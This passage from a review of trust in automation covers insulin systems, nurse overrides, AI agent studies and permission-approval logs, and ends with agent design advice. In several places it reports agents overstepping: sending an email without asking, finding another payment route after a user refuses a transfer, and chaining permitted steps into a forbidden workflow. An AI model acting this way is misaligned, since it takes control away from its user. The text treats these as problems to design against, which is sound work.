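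That calculation gives every result equal weight. If one of the 12 errors would have caused severe hypoglycaemia and the 14 harms were mildly high glucose readings, the user was right to intervene. A fuller score would weight each result by its severity, K in the decision rule, and subtract the effort of making 40 overrides.

It also helps to split the decisions by situation. Suppose 50 of the 200 came around exercise.

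| | Around exercise | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50 | 150 |
| Device right | 30 (60%) | 140 (93%) |
| Overrides | 15 | 25 |
| Warranted overrides | 11 | 1 |
| Net change in good results | +9 | −11 |

The totals are the same as before, but we can now draw useful advice from them. This user should keep overriding the system around exercise and leave it alone at other times, which would raise the share of good results to almost 90%. Telling them simply to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would be wrong in one of the two situations.

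A cruder method compares how often the user relies on the device with how often it is right. Here the figures, 80% and 85%, look closely matched, but most of the overrides were mistaken. Schrills (2025), in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, describes an experiment in which a similar match was misleading. In each task, 149 people picked which of five pictures of coloured shapes broke a hidden rule, with an AI recommending an answer. The instructions gave the AI's reliability as 80%. In the scored rounds it was always right, but participants followed it only about 80% of the time.

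Schrills suggests that people may have matched their rate of agreement to the reliability they had been told. That is a poor strategy even if the figure is true, because rejecting one answer in five helps only if the rejected answers are wrong. The match could also be a coincidence, since participants could inspect the pictures and may have misjudged some. Either way, they did not learn how reliable the AI was. They found out the rule after every ten tasks and could have checked the AI's answers against it, but at the end they estimated its reliability at 73% on average.

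### How nurses overruled insulin software

With a real device, someone has to decide which overrides were warranted. The LOGIC-2 trial did this for nurses in intensive care. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, randomised 1,550 adults in three Belgian and Dutch hospitals. For 777 of them, software advised the bedside nurse how much insulin to give and when to measure glucose next, and the nurse had to confirm or overrule each recommendation. For the rest, nurses worked out the doses themselves. Glucose was in the target range for a median of 67% of the time with the software and 47% without it. Severe hypoglycaemia was no more common with the software.

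Dubois and colleagues classed an overrule as minor if the nurse's dose differed from the advice by less than 1 unit an hour, and as major otherwise. Nurses made 240 minor and 147 major overrules across nearly 21,000 pieces of advice. The researchers judged 14 of the major ones (9.5%) to be justified, and nurses had made only two of those to avoid hypoglycaemia.

In the invented example, the equivalent figure was 30%. The nurses seem to have overruled the software rarely, and usually without good reason when they overruled it by a large amount. However, Dubois and colleagues do not explain who judged the overrules or by what standard. An overrule can look needless afterwards even if the nurse had a good reason at the time, such as expecting a patient's feeding to stop. Guo and colleagues' objection to hindsight applies here too, so a fair judge should have only the information that the nurse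 had.

A bigger gap is that nobody graded the roughly 20,500 pieces of advice the nurses accepted. If one in a thousand contained a serious error, the nurses missed about 21 errors and caught 14, or 40%. If one in a hundred did, they missed about 205 and caught only 6%. The number of justified overrules is 14 in both cases, so it can't show what share of errors the nurses caught. To estimate that share, researchers could mix the overruled advice with a random sample of accepted advice and have experts grade it all without knowing which was which.

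Some users reject a device without overruling any particular decision. For 80 of the 777 patients, the software went unused for more than eight hours. Someone who switches off a pump's automation for a weekend leaves no overrides to grade either, so researchers should also record how long a device is switched off.

Nurses at the Amsterdam hospital made major overrules to 1.8% of the software's advice, compared with 0.75% in Leuven and 0.48% in Hasselt. Yet the software improved glucose control most in Amsterdam. Nurses may therefore have trusted the advice least where it helped most. The evidence for this is weak, because Amsterdam also used a wider glucose target and contributed only 20 major overrules.

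These were professionals treating other people, with accurate readings from arterial blood and full-time intensive care doctors on the unit. A pump user decides alone about their own body, sometimes half asleep, but may know things that no nurse or algorithm would, such as that they are about to cycle home. The 9.5% is therefore a poor guide to how many of a pump user's overrides are warranted, but researchers could use the same grading method to measure that.

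### What questionnaires capture

INSPIRE is a questionnaire about automated insulin delivery. Before starting on a system, people rate statements about what they expect it to do for their glucose control, daily activities, social life, risk of complications and family. Later they rate the same statements based on their experience. The version in *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control* has 17 items for young people and 21 for parents, and is scored out of 100.

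The before-and-after design is good at detecting disappointment, such as the fall in scores among adolescents on a fully closed system. But neither score measures how often the algorithm dosed well, so the comparison cannot establish whether the adolescents expected too much or later judged the system too harshly. INSPIRE also combines trust with benefit, so a parent may give high marks because the family sleeps better, yet still check every dose before a football match. Its results as a measure of benefit are mixed. *Measures of Patient-Reported Expectations, Acceptance, and Satisfaction Using Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* describes two randomised trials in children and adolescents, one of which found a positive experience and the other no difference between the groups.

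Other questionnaires measure perceived transparency, which is how well users think they can follow what a system is doing. This seems closer to calibration, because people who understand a device ought to know when it will fail. Schrills tested this by showing 70 people with type 1 diabetes scenarios in which a simulated algorithm calculated an insulin dose. One group saw four of the algorithm's inputs, such as current glucose and activity, and the other groups saw eight or twelve. After every 15 scenarios, participants rated how well they could see, understand and predict the way the system processed information. After 60 scenarios, they predicted the algorithm's dose in 20 new cases.

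People who felt they understood the algorithm also tended to trust it, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.85. But their ratings before the test were only weakly correlated with how well they predicted its doses (no correlation was larger than 0.17, and none was significant). After 45 scenarios, those who saw more inputs rated the system as more transparent, but they did not then predict its doses significantly better. All the ratings fell after the prediction test, probably because participants discovered how little they could predict.

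Seventy people are too few to rule out a modest link. The algorithm may also have been hard for anyone to predict, since it learned from about 300 made-up cases and explained only 38% of the variation in the test cases. Still, the experiment is a good reason to follow any question about understanding with a test. People can easily answer a confident yes to "Do you understand how your pump works?", so researchers could also ask "What will your pump do in the next hour if you go for a run now?" and check the answer.

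Trust questionnaires may change the behaviour under study, because people who have just thought about whether to trust a machine may then treat it differently. In the picture experiment, Schrills asked some participants trust questions before the first scored round and others before the second, while a control group got none. Neither a single question nor a full scale detectably changed how often people followed the AI. That is reassuring for short experiments, but a pump user who answers such questions every day for months may react differently.

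Analyses of the same experiment give mixed evidence on how closely trust ratings track reliance. One found correlations of 0.42 and 0.45, while another found that adding trust ratings hardly improved the prediction of reliance. Researchers studying reliance should therefore measure it directly.

### Asking at the moment of decision

Asking a short question at the time of each decision avoids some of these problems. Biswas and colleagues asked participants, after every answer, how likely the AI was to get the next one right, from 0 to 100. The researchers had set its accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning trips and 90% for questions about pictures. Because belief and performance were on the same scale, they could subtract one from the other to get the size of the error, which they could not have done with a trust rating of 4 out of 5.

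Repeated questions also show how fast people learn. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that probability theory would recommend:

change = (outcome − belief) / (w + n)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and n is the number of outcomes seen so far, including the latest. The weight w reflects how firmly the person held their starting belief. The researchers estimated w by asking people at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

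Someone who starts at 50% with a weight of 4 should raise their belief by (1 − 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.1, to 60%, after a first right answer. The participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would mean 55%. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next one 3 to 4 points more confident, though the AI's accuracy in the first task did not predict its accuracy in the second. A device user may be equally slow to notice that a software update has made an insulin system better at handling meals, or that a worn electrode has made a device worse.

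An insulin app could ask a similar question: "If you do nothing, how likely is your glucose to be in range in two hours?" Suppose a user answers 90% on 50 occasions and is in range on only 35 of them, or 70%. Their trust is 20 points too high in those situations. But users will often intervene, and researchers then can't see what the system would have achieved alone. Leaving those occasions out would remove many of the moments when the user had doubts. A simulator could estimate the missing results, but only as well as it models that person's body.

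The participants in this experiment also saw the correct answer after every trial, which device users rarely do. When implant users voted between two programs in daily life, the votes recorded which one they liked, and nobody tested which one let them understand more. People can prefer a device they know to be less accurate, as some of Zaman and colleagues' participants did with the autonomous prosthetic hand. A survey should therefore ask about accuracy and preference separately.

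Surveys in daily life also have gaps. Users cannot answer them while asleep, when an insulin system does some of its most important work, and are likely to ignore them when busy. For example, a prosthesis user carrying a tray down the stairs is relying heavily on the hand but cannot respond on a phone.

### Workload and spare attention

Workload scales help to estimate E, the effort that a device saves or adds, rather than trust. A common one, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. Schrills used it in the insulin experiment. People who saw twelve inputs spent more than twice as long on their predictions as those who saw four, but did not report a higher workload. A device can thus take up more of someone's time without feeling like more work, so a study needs to measure both time and perceived workload.

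Dubois and colleagues measured nurses' workload by the interval between blood tests. By that measure, the software increased the workload, because it required about ten tests a day instead of eight. They suggest that nurses may have benefited from no longer having to work out the dose, but the interval between tests does not measure that benefit.

Low workload is also ambiguous, because a user may feel at ease either when the device is working well or when they have stopped checking one that isn't. Reaction-time tasks, which measure spare attention, have the same weakness. They can detect whether automation helps or hinders the user. Shared control sped up responses in Trout and colleagues' cube test, and large automation errors slowed them under two of Mouchoux and colleagues' three control schemes. But someone who has wrongly stopped watching the hand will also respond quickly.

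To tell whether a user is justifiably at ease with the device or neglecting it, researchers could make it fail occasionally during the task. If the user responds quickly to the beep and still notices the failures, they have attention to spare and are using some of it to monitor the device. If they respond quickly but miss the failures, they are relying on the device too much, at least if the failures have serious consequences. This test is harmless with a prosthetic hand and a sponge ball, but with an insulin system it would have to be run in a simulator.

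### Four years of pump logs

Device logs record what people do for months or years without relying on self-report. But they don't record people's reasons, so the same log can have very different explanations. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* analysed the logs of 48 people diagnosed at ages 10 to 16 who used a hybrid closed loop for up to 48 months. Over that time, meal boluses fell from 58% to 34% of their daily insulin. The algorithm delivered nearly all the rest.

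This may reflect growing trust, with young people leaving more and more of the dosing to the algorithm. If they were right to do so, their reliance was justified. They may instead have been forgetting to announce meals, or their bodies' need for insulin may have changed. The other figures in the logs help to test these explanations.

| Months since diagnosis | 0–3 | 12–15 | 21–24 | 42–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
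| Meal boluses as a share of daily insulin | 58% | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Insulin in meal boluses, units a day | 15.1 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| Meal boluses a day | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Carbohydrate announced, grams a day | 236 | 259 | 196 | 184 |
| Insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, units | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Rise in glucose after an announced meal, mg/dL | 49 | 54 | 57 | 59 |
| Time in range | 81% | 70% | 72% | 65% |

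Changing insulin needs probably explain much of the early fall. People who have just developed type 1 diabetes still make some insulin, but gradually stop. Growth and puberty raise their needs further. In the first 15 months, the meal share fell by 13 points even though participants gave slightly more meal boluses and announced more carbohydrate, so missed announcements cannot be the main reason.

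The amounts of insulin support the same conclusion. Dividing the meal insulin by its share of the total gives a total of roughly 26 units a day at the start and 65 at the end. Over the four years, the young people increased the insulin they gave themselves for meals by nearly half, but its share fell because all other insulin roughly quadrupled, from about 11 units a day to 43.

Missed announcements are a more plausible explanation for the later years. Between months 21–24 and months 42–48, meal boluses fell from 5.0 to 3.7 a day and time in range fell from 72% to 65%. If participants had still been announcing 236 grams of carbohydrate a day at the end, their meal insulin would have been about 28 units, or 44% of the total. By this rough estimate, the drop in announced carbohydrate accounts for about 10 of the 24 percentage points by which the meal share fell. But there were no food diaries,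 so some of the drop may be because participants ate less carbohydrate or fewer snacks.

The researchers measured the glucose rise after meals only for meals that participants had announced, so the larger rise can't support the same explanation. It suggests instead that the boluses for those meals were too small, either because the carbohydrate ratios had not kept up with participants' needs or because participants were underestimating larger portions. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* concludes that missed and insufficient boluses both contributed and that the algorithm partly made up for them.

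If the algorithm had fully replaced the missing boluses, time in range should have held steady, but it fell by 16 points. For the group as a whole, then, the greater reliance on automated dosing was not fully justified, though it explains only part of the decline. The steepest fall, from 81% to 70%, came while participants were still giving as many meal boluses as before, and glucose becomes harder to control as the body's own insulin runs out.

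Some individuals may have relied on the algorithm sensibly. The same trends appeared among the 30 participants who averaged at least 70% time in range. Someone with good control may reasonably accept a somewhat higher reading after a snack to have one less thing to do at school. The logs do not record that effort, so they cannot show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Only 29 to 42 people contributed data to each period, so part of any change may reflect differences in who was included. According to the paper's declaration of interests, several of the researchers advise CamDiab, which makes the algorithm, and one is a director. They therefore have an interest in finding that the algorithm compensates for its users' lapses, though they report plainly that time in range fell.

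A few days of food photographs each year would have shown which meals went unannounced. Researchers would still have to ask why, because the logs look the same whether a teenager forgets a bolus or skips it because they trust the algorithm to handle a snack.

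## What people want to hand over to AI agents

An insulin system does one job, but an AI agent may look up a bill, book a flight and write to a professor in one afternoon. Its user must decide which tasks to delegate as well as how closely to watch each one. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions in short sessions with simulated tasks. The main exception is coding agents, which write and run software, because their makers have logs from people who have used them hundreds of times.

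### Five tasks and one email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used chatbots, but none had used an agent with this range of abilities. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on several 1-to-5 scales.

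| Task | Stakes, as set by the researchers | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

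Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internships or the submission check. They also wanted it to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the combination of two features: the email can't be taken back, and another person sees it. High stakes alone did not have the same effect, since students rated the high-stakes submission check much like the low-stakes tasks.

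That comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent in the submission check never took a high-stakes action. It only identified the final version of an assignment and looked for missing materials, and the student could review its answer before submitting anything. If the agent had submitted the assignment itself, students might have objected as strongly as they did to the email.

The email's quality may also have affected trust, because students rated it the least successful of the five results. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and novelty could have affected the ratings. But trust recovered to 3.95 in the next task, which suggests that the email did not lower students' trust in the agent in general.

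Pochampally and colleagues describe this trust as calibrated task by task, and it shows specificity in Lee and See's sense. But the study measured the agent's performance only by the students' own rating of its success, so it can't show whether the students trusted the agent too much or too little.

### Regret after a good result

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret that an agent did something they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well.

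One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. The student gave the instruction before the text existed, and might have wanted to add or remove something after reading the draft.

People can also reasonably regret a decision that turned out well. If a student can read a draft email in 20 seconds and a wrong one could damage their relationship with a professor, sending it unread is a poor decision under the decision rule, even if the professor likes it.

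Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule in their folder without telling them. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. The students could easily have deleted the file, so irreversibility doesn't explain their reaction. Wanting to be told what an agent has done is a smaller demand than wanting to approve it beforehand.

The evidence for delegation regret has some weaknesses. After each task, students had to name its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints. The researchers inferred regret from these comments and did not measure it directly with a scale. They also used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing them first. With an agent that always shows a draft, the same students might have rated the email task much like the others. However, the students knew the email was going to a test account and might have been more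 cautious with a real professor.

None of the students ruled out using such an agent again, but nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks.

### What people would rather keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group about many more tasks, all hypothetical. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each of the 289 participants, all US adults who had used AI, rated one scenario per area. They imagined an AI system that could do the whole task, then chose how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

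Travel had the highest average score, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored by far the lowest, at 1.51, and people wanted the AI to do nothing in 32% of those scenarios. People were divided on personal finance, choosing to hand over everything in 17% of answers and nothing in 19%. Across all nine areas, each extreme accounted for about 15% of answers. Both extremes were less common among 64 students whom Pochampally and colleagues surveyed when recruiting for their experiment, where 6% preferred to delegate fully and 5% preferred to keep full manual control.

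In Wheeler and colleagues' study, trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas, but did not predict delegation after adjustment for the other factors.

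People who feared that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. The decision rule can account for this, because the effort E is partly a benefit for someone who enjoys planning a holiday. That person may sensibly refuse an agent's help even if the agent would plan the trip better.

Communication ranked near the top in this survey, but an email caused the most concern in the OpenClaw experiment. These results are compatible because the survey was about how much of the work an AI should do, while the experiment was about whether it should check with the user before acting. Someone might want an agent to write all their routine emails and still want to approve each one before it is sent.

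Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task, and conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. One participant wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers mentioned review, approval or a final say, while 66.2% included a request for help or advice and 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task. People may take the right to approve for granted and think of it only when an agent acts without asking, as happened with the students.

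### Trust that does not follow performance

If trust determines what people delegate, it matters whether they trust agents that perform well. But people judge an agent partly on its work on unrelated tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried impressions of an AI from one task to the next. After accounting for those impressions, they found that the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task had no separate effect on what people expected in the new one.

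Expectations also differed before the AI had done anything. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be 8.4 percentage points higher. People who were confident in their own ability delegated less than others with the same belief about the AI.

This carry-over seems to conflict with the students' task-by-task trust. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that a general impression of an agent's competence may carry over, while the wish for control depends on the action. That is plausible, but neither experiment measured both the impression and the wish for control in the same people. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI also answered questions but didn't act on anyone's behalf.

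A second problem is that a flawed plan can look convincing. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the steps, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

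After each stage, participants said whether they trusted that stage to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, about 50% of these judgements were calibrated. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would also score 50%.

Most participants trusted the agent's plans whether they were good or flawed. On tasks that began with a good plan, between 75% and 97% of participants had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% did on tasks that began with a flawed plan. One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Among the 63 people who could not intervene, 89% trusted this plan, and 52% trusted the way the agent carried it out, although the result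 was wrong every time.

People in this experiment trusted nearly every plan, which is the main reason their trust was much better calibrated when the plan was good. Their trust was almost unrelated to the plan's quality (a correlation of 0.06). He and colleagues also found that involving users had no significant effect on their trust in the agent and did not improve calibration. Wheeler and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that plan quality and user involvement shaped trust, but the results only partly support the claim about quality and do not support the claim about involvement.

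Involvement had mixed effects on the results. Editing lowered the average quality of all three good plans and improved only one of the three flawed ones. Correcting the steps helped with a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. About 22% of people who could correct the steps got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Involvement also made the work more demanding.

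That agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than the models in current agents, so its success rates are out of date, but the finding that people had difficulty spotting its errors may still hold. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave a far more capable coding agent to 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

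The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. With no further guidance, the agent invented the missing information from some of the data and then "predicted" it from the same data, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had this error in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it.

People who said beforehand that they trusted such agents were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. People's own accounts of how they use agents also didn't match what they did. The 12 participants with less data-science expertise overestimated how closely they would stay involved by about one point on a five-point scale, while the eight experts were about right on average. However, participants had described their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar to many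 of them.

People who kept more control understood their analysis better but completed less of it. One designer sent the agent only two prompts and submitted every required part, but could not explain how the model worked. In the second prompt, the designer asked whether the work met all the requirements, but this check missed an error in the work. A data scientist answered every question about the analysis correctly but had completed only an eighth of it.

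Expertise improved understanding only for the people who applied it to the task. Experts scored an average of 51% on understanding and the others 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One expert who understood little had handed the whole job to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing their work. The time limit probably exaggerated the conflict between understanding the work and finishing it, because the company had given job applicants several days for the same task.

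### Approvals and interruptions in daily use

The tasks in these experiments had no real consequences, such as losing money or offending a professor, and no session lasted much more than two hours. Many people in the device studies had used their device for months or years, and its mistakes could affect their own bodies. New users of insulin systems tended to relax over time. The students' wish to approve every email may also fade, or it may last, and Pochampally and colleagues leave that question to longer studies.

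Logs from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, cover a longer period, but they record what people did, not how much they trusted the agent. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

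Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one prompt. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving each step, but letting the agent run and intervening when something needs to change. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This resembles the insulin users' corrections for forgotten food.

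The increase in interruptions is small, as The Decoder notes. In sessions of four turns, users would go from interrupting once every five sessions to about once every three. That could be adequate supervision or far too little, because the logs do not record how many errors users missed. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the figures could partly reflect who stayed.

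These figures are also consistent with the students' reaction to the email. Programmers can usually undo a change to their code. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer. People may approve code automatically and still want to read their emails before an agent sends them.

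Users also tend to keep some kinds of decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to classify the decisions in each. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts, compared with five for novices. Ma and colleagues found that experts were more likely to steer the agent closely. These findings could both be true, because an expert can make the important decisions in one precise prompt and leave a lot of work to the agent. Experts may also adapt to the task. One expert studied by Ma and colleagues normally read only the agent's summaries, but worked more manually at first when the data were unfamiliar. After adjusting for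 the type of work, its value and other factors, Anthropic found a smaller gap between novices and experts, with 9% more actions for each step up its five-point expertise scale, or about 40% more from bottom to top.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who approve each action accept 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show over-reliance. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

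The testers worked in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are almost always harmless, much as insulin users may stop responding to frequent false alarms.

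Users were much more critical of plans than of permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans come up less often and concern what to do, which users mostly decide for themselves. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have found a mistake, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment accepted most flawed plans. Still, people seem to give more thought to an occasional plan than to a long series of small requests. A student who insists on approving every email may read the first few drafts closely but approve later ones with little attention.

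## Designing and testing AI agents with the device evidence

People tend to stop reading approval requests that are almost always harmless, so an agent's designer has to decide which requests are worth making. The device studies can inform that decision and five others: how users override the agent, how they correct it, what goal they can set, when it should warn them, and what it should do when it cannot continue. None of the studies involved an AI agent, so they cannot show that a design based on them works for one.

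Suppose a freelance translator gives an agent access to her email and the account she uses to pay bills. The agent takes 50 actions on a typical working day.

| Action | Times a day | Can she undo it? | Does anyone else see it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search messages | 24 | Nothing changes | No | Agent |
| Label, file or archive | 12 | Yes | No | Agent |
| Draft a reply or prepare a payment | 10 | Yes | No | Agent |
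| Send an email | 3 | No | Yes | Translator |
| Make a payment | 1 | Seldom | Yes | Translator |

### Which actions stay with the user

Users of a camera-based prosthetic hand did well when they performed only the step that the software did badly, but just twelve people took part. The trial of simplified meal announcements is better evidence that a small contribution from the user can be enough if it provides what the machine lacks.

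The table leaves actions to the translator for a different reason, which is that she can't undo them and other people see them. Even if the agent writes better emails than she does, she should still read them before it sends them, because D in the decision rule depends on how much harm a failure does as well as how often it happens.

Pochampally and colleagues, whose students objected to the unapproved email, propose that agents show a preview before any action of this kind. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews. The researchers also suggest letting users set rules by type of action, such as always asking before sending and never before searching, but warn that too many settings may lead people to choose rules that are far too loose or too strict. A sensible default, like the table's last column, would spare most users the work of setting rules.

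*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives an order for applying such rules. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The translator might forbid the agent to change her bank password or forward her mail to a new address. She might also bar it from some folders. Reading a file changes nothing, but several of the students disliked it when the agent looked through unrelated financial documents to find a deadline.

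### Fifty approvals or four

At 20 seconds per request, the translator would spend nearly 17 minutes a day if she had to approve everything. Approving only the three emails and the payment would take 80 seconds. People may also welcome fewer requests for reasons besides the time saved. Adults in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* described better sleep and more mental capacity for other things once they no longer had to dose for meals.

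Extra requests also make the important ones less useful. Let w be the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that the user spots the error, K the cost of the error and E the effort of checking. A request is worth making if

w × c × K > E.

Suppose the agent mislabels 2% of messages and each mistake takes 30 seconds to fix. Even perfect checking would save an average of 0.6 seconds per message, and each check takes 20 seconds. Suppose also that 1% of payments are wrong, and that each wrong payment takes five hours to sort out. If the translator caught 17% of the wrong payments, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands early in a session, each check would save her an average of 31 seconds, more than the 20 it takes. If she caught 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more requests, each check would save only 9 seconds. On these figures, asking her to check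 labels as well can lower her catch rate so much that checking payments no longer saves time.

The exact numbers mean little, since a hurried user spends less than 20 seconds and people may guard their own money more carefully than they guard a test environment. But the problem also exists outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

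Coding agents avoid many permission prompts by working in a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cuts prompts by 84%. A sandbox would help the translator less, because an email has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with harm from a series of individually permitted steps, which can include the 46 actions that nobody approves. For example, the agent might replace a supplier's bank details in the address book on Monday, file the bank's alert out of sight on Tuesday, and ask on Wednesday to pay the supplier's usual invoice. The payment request looks routine unless it also shows that the details changed two days earlier. So the four remaining requests need to describe the consequences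 of the whole series.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that users of commercial agents often must either approve actions themselves or rely on an AI reviewer over which they have little or no control. These reviewers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions.

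### An override that always works

When a prosthetic hand blends the user's commands with the software's, the user may not be able to overrule the software even with full effort. In Mouchoux and colleagues' small experiment, partial overrides also slowed users down, because software that keeps its own target tends to undo the user's correction.

Agents can do something similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when a user denies a permission request. If the translator refuses a bank transfer, her agent might pay the same invoice with a stored card. Her refusal should therefore apply to paying that invoice by any method.

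She also needs a stop button that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Separate software should cut off the agent's access to her mail and bank, cancel anything in the queue and stop any other agents it has started. The button should work from her phone, and access should stay off until she restores it. A two-minute delay before each email is sent would give her time to notice a mistake while she can still stop it, which an insulin user cannot do once a dose is in the body. After a stop, she should see a list of what has already gone out, as a pump shows how much insulin is still active.

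A user with full authority to override a system can make things worse. Some of the users in *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* overrode their system whenever they had doubts, and later called this counterproductive. It would be better to show the translator how her past overrides turned out than to limit her ability to override, because insulin users who faced such limits sometimes found a way around them.

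### A way to correct the agent openly

Some users of automated insulin systems enter false meals because they cannot openly ask for more insulin. It is unclear how often this happens, how much harm it does, and whether Boost, the official alternative, improves glucose control.

The translator's agent pays every invoice the day before it is due. One month her proofreader is short of money and asks to be paid early. If the agent accepts no exceptions, the translator can still pay him early by changing the due date on the invoice. But then the accounts are wrong, and an agent that learns from them may start paying the proofreader early every month. A "pay now" command would make the same payment and keep the record accurate. The command should apply once unless the translator chooses otherwise, just as Boost ends automatically.

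*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button next to "Approve" and "Reject", so the user can edit an action before it happens. This is useful when an email has the wrong tone, but participants in He and colleagues' experiment who edited an agent's good plans made them worse on average. As with the forgotten cake, stepping in makes most sense when the user has information that the machine lacks. The translator might edit an email because she knows the client has just lost a parent, but she has less reason to rearrange the agent's steps for finding an old contract.

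### A goal the user can set

Users of the CamAPS FX insulin app choose a glucose target and leave the doses to the algorithm. Because users chose their own targets, the evidence is better on whether they want such a setting than on how it affects them.

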